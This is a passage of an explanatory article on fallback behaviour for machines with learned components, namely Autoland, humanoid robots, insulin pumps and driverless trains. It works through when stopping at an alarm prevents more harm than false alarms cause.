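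Neither account mentions a learned component. Autoland is still a useful model for aircraft that may one day have one, because a similar fallback could take over from a learned pilot as well as from a human one. The fallback would have to keep the aircraft flying until it reached a suitable runway, which would take more than 22 minutes from 150 kilometers away at 400 km/h. Autoland replaces only the pilot, so a safe landing still depends on the engine, flight controls, navigation and power supply working until the aircraft is on the ground.

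Autoland has had one recorded activation in a real emergency, and the aircraft landed safely. At 95% confidence, that one success rules out only success rates below 5%. The tests required for certification are presumably much better evidence of its reliability.

Activating Autoland needlessly would mainly cause a diversion and some disruption at the chosen airport. The system can therefore start on fairly weak evidence that the pilot is unconscious, provided the landing is reliable.

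### Walking robots

The usual emergency stop for an industrial robot arm, called a Category 0 stop, cuts the power to its motors. The arm is bolted to the floor, and its brakes hold it still. A humanoid robot has to balance actively while it walks, so cutting its power makes it fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A 70-kilogram robot whose center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor releases about 620 joules when it falls, some of which may go into a person standing next to it.

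In many humanoids the learned part is the walking controller, a neural network that chooses joint movements many times a second. If that network fails, something else has to balance the robot almost immediately. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a pole of length $\ell$. A small lean $\theta_0$ then grows over time as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\ell$ at 0.9 meters, a lean of 3 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. The robot probably passes the point of no return well before that, so the monitor and the backup controller together have perhaps half a second.

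No finished standard covers what the robot should do in that time. ISO's proposal for one notes that existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover machines that balance actively. The resulting document, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a committee draft under review. The engineering association IEEE (2025) also named stability as one of three critical themes for humanoid standards.

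A sensible fallback would keep the motors powered while the robot puts both feet down and lowers its body to the floor, and only then cut the power. This corresponds to a Category 1 stop, a controlled stop followed by removal of power. It makes false alarms much less harmful, because a robot that sits down needlessly loses a minute of work, while one that collapses may injure someone. But the robot must still be able to balance to sit down, just as a car needs some perception to pull over. If the same network controls both walking and sitting down, the robot has no fallback when that network fails.

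### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the dose every few minutes. Stopping the pump is not safe for long, because many users make no insulin of their own. The fallback is therefore a fixed background dose, called the basal rate, which a doctor or the user programmed in advance.

The US medical regulator FDA describes this fallback in its review of one such pump, the Omnipod 5. The pump normally calculates a dose every five minutes. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it switches to a limited mode and delivers no more than the programmed basal rate. The fallback errs toward too little insulin because too much can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar fairly quickly, while too little usually takes hours to do serious harm.

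The part that learns is easiest to identify in a competing pump from the MiniMed family, whose algorithm continually adapts to the wearer's insulin needs, according to an FDA summary hosted by Innolitics. Before it starts, the algorithm needs at least two days of daily insulin totals and five consecutive hours of delivery history. The pump's fallback, Safe Basal, delivers insulin at a rate the algorithm has determined but stops adjusting it to current glucose readings, according to a comparison by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026). If the algorithm has misjudged the wearer's needs, the fallback rate may be wrong too. A rate that a doctor programmed by hand avoids this problem but may be out of date.

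A missing signal is easy to notice, but a sensor that reads too high keeps sending plausible numbers, and the pump may deliver more insulin than the user needs. MiniMed's Safe Basal can also start when the system flags the sensor's readings as possibly inaccurate. The user then has to enter a blood glucose measurement before a timer runs out, or the pump leaves automated mode. Another pump, the iLet, can run for up to 72 hours on measurements that the user enters, according to Stony Brook Medicine.

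An insulin pump running at its basal rate is fail-degraded, and a short period at that rate does little harm even if it was unnecessary. The pump can therefore switch to its basal rate on much weaker evidence than an aircraft or a car needs before falling back.

### Weighing needless stops against real failures

A short sum makes this comparison exact. Let $\lambda_r$ be the rate at which a real need to stop arises and $\lambda_f$ the rate of false alarms. Let $H_{\text{stop}}$ be the average harm that one stop causes, and $H_{\text{fail}}$ the average harm if the machine carries on despite a real need. If the machine stops at every alarm and each stop prevents that harm, the net benefit per hour is

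$$B = \lambda_r H_{\text{fail}} - (\lambda_r + \lambda_f) H_{\text{stop}}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine needs to stop once in 100,000 hours and has a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, so 99% of its stops are unnecessary. Each stop causes 0.00001 deaths on average, and each failure to stop when needed causes 0.01. Stopping at every alarm then prevents about ten times as many deaths as it causes ($10^{-7}$ per hour compared with about $10^{-8}$), even though most stops are unnecessary.

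If false alarms rise to one per 100 hours, the stops cause slightly more than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour and the gain disappears. In general, stopping pays only if

$$\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_r + \lambda_f} > \frac{H_{\text{stop}}}{H_{\text{fail}}}.$$

The left side is the share of stops that are justified. In the example, the right side is 0.001, so at least one stop in 1,000 must be justified.

This calculation assumes that the monitor catches every real need to stop. If it catches only half, the benefit is halved and the limit on false alarms tightens to about one per 200 hours. Making the monitor more sensitive helps only if the extra catches prevent more deaths than the extra false alarms cause. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of real needs with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and a more sensitive setting catches 95% with one per 500 hours. The extra catches prevent $5 \times 10^{-9}$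 deaths per hour, while the extra stops cause $10^{-8}$. Stopping at the new setting still prevents more deaths than it causes, but by a smaller margin than at the old one.

Besides any deaths, needless stops also disrupt service. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a railway that runs 100 driverless trains for 18 hours a day has almost two needless stops every day. Each blocks the line until an authorized person has dealt with it. That person finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 and may start to approve restarts by habit, even when there is a real fault. This would cancel some of the calculated benefit of stopping.

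### What moves the break-even point

Designers can tolerate more false alarms if they make each stop less harmful. The next table keeps the rate of real needs to stop at one per 100,000 hours and $H_{\text{fail}}$ at 0.01. For the highway stops, it uses the invented risks given earlier for standing in a lane and on the shoulder.

| Response to an alarm | Deaths per response | Pays if false alarms are rarer than one per |
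|---|---|---|
| Stop as in the example above | 0.00001 | 100 hours |
| Stop in a highway lane, help after 30 minutes | 0.00025 | 2,600 hours |
| Stop in a highway lane, help after 6 minutes | 0.00005 | 500 hours |
| Stop on the shoulder, help after 30 minutes | 0.000025 | 250 hours |
| Stop on the shoulder, help after 6 minutes | 0.000005 | 50 hours |
| Slow down and drive on, preventing 80% of the harm | 0.000001 | 13 hours |

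If a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours and the car responds to each alarm by stopping in the highway lane and waiting half an hour for help, the stops would cause two and a half times as many deaths as they prevented. The same monitor would be well worth having if the car could reach the shoulder. A manufacturer that can't improve the monitor can still reduce deaths by making the car able to reach a safer stopping place or, to a lesser extent, by recovering it sooner.

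A degraded mode tolerates the most false alarms but prevents less harm when the alarm is real. Stopping as in the first row does slightly better than slowing down at one false alarm per 1,000 hours, but slowing down does better once false alarms are more frequent than about one per 450 hours. This supports a staged response, in which the car slows at the first sign of trouble and stops only if further checks confirm it.

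The same calculation applies to the other machines. On open track $H_{\text{stop}}$ is tiny, so the six-channel train can brake at any disagreement. In a tunnel $H_{\text{stop}}$ is larger, so the same detector ought to meet a stricter limit there. For the humanoid, the ratio of $H_{\text{stop}}$ to $H_{\text{fail}}$ depends almost entirely on whether it sits down or falls. If cutting the power makes it fall, and the fall is as harmful as the original hazard, cutting the power is not worthwhile however accurate the monitor is.

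### When nobody knows the rates

However, engineers seldom know these rates for a learned component, because real needs are rare and many come from situations nobody has thought of. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how far safe.trAIn, a German research project, got with a learned obstacle detector for a driverless regional train. The project could not demonstrate that the detector was reliable in unusual cases, or that synthetic training images were close enough to real ones. It did not address how to handle the network's uncertainty. Experts had to set many of the pass marks by judgment, because nobody could determine how a given score affected the train's safety.

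Published rates can also depend on an assumption of independence that is hard to check. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a pair misses 0.16% if its channels err independently. They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs every 12 hours. (These inputs imply about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ dangerous misses per hour for a single pair, but the paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$.) For three independent pairs they calculate $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is below their limit of $10^{-7}$. But if all three pairs share even 0.1% of their misses, the rate rises to about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, above the limit. The paper proposes a statistical test for independence within each pair, based on which pixels each channel relied on. Such a test would have to be extremely sensitive to rule out an overlap this small, and two channels can rely on different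 pixels and still both miss a distant object.

Engineers can still use the calculation in reverse, to find how often real needs to stop must arise for stopping to be the better choice. False alarms are common enough to count, and Zeller and Schnitzer mention that this can be done safely in "shadow mode", where the detector runs during normal operation but has no control over the train. If it raises no false alarm in 3,000 hours, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per 1,000 hours. With the other figures from the example, stopping is then the better choice if real needs arise more than about once in a million hours. An expert may be confident that they arise more often than that, even without knowing whether the rate is one in 50,000 hours or one in 200,000.

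Another approach is to make stops so harmless that the rates hardly matter. The German project described in Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) automates trips between depots and stations, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. The train sounds its horn, brakes normally or makes an emergency stop, depending on which zone ahead contains an obstacle. It compares its sensor data with a digital map to reduce false detections. No safety function uses machine learning, and the train does not classify obstacles, so it reacts the same way to every type of object on the track. A person at the control center decides what happens after a stop. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a train has since made the driverless trip from depot to station, detecting and reacting to obstacles on the way.

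A presentation by safe.trAIn (2025) started from the opposite assumption, that only machine learning can detect obstacles. The two projects disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of train. A slow, empty train can brake for anything on the track, including things that a driver would ignore. A regional train full of passengers would lose far more time that way and might stop in a tunnel, so it would benefit much more from a detector that can tell a plastic bag from a person.

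Designers can also leave uncertain decisions to people. *D38.4* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports a Dutch trial in which a driverless passenger train ran without passengers among ordinary traffic between Hengelo and Enschede, with remote driving as its fallback. Remote driving avoids the need to trust an untested detector, but it depends on a radio link and an available driver.

Once a machine is in service, its operators can measure the share of justified stops directly by recording what they find after each one. In the example, the break-even share is one in 1,000. If 3,000 stops in a row turn out to be needless, the operators can be 95% confident that the true share is below that and that the fallback is doing more harm than good. They can fairly easily judge whether a stop was justified if there was a tree on the track, but this is much harder if the only evidence is that the network was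 uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the machine had carried on.
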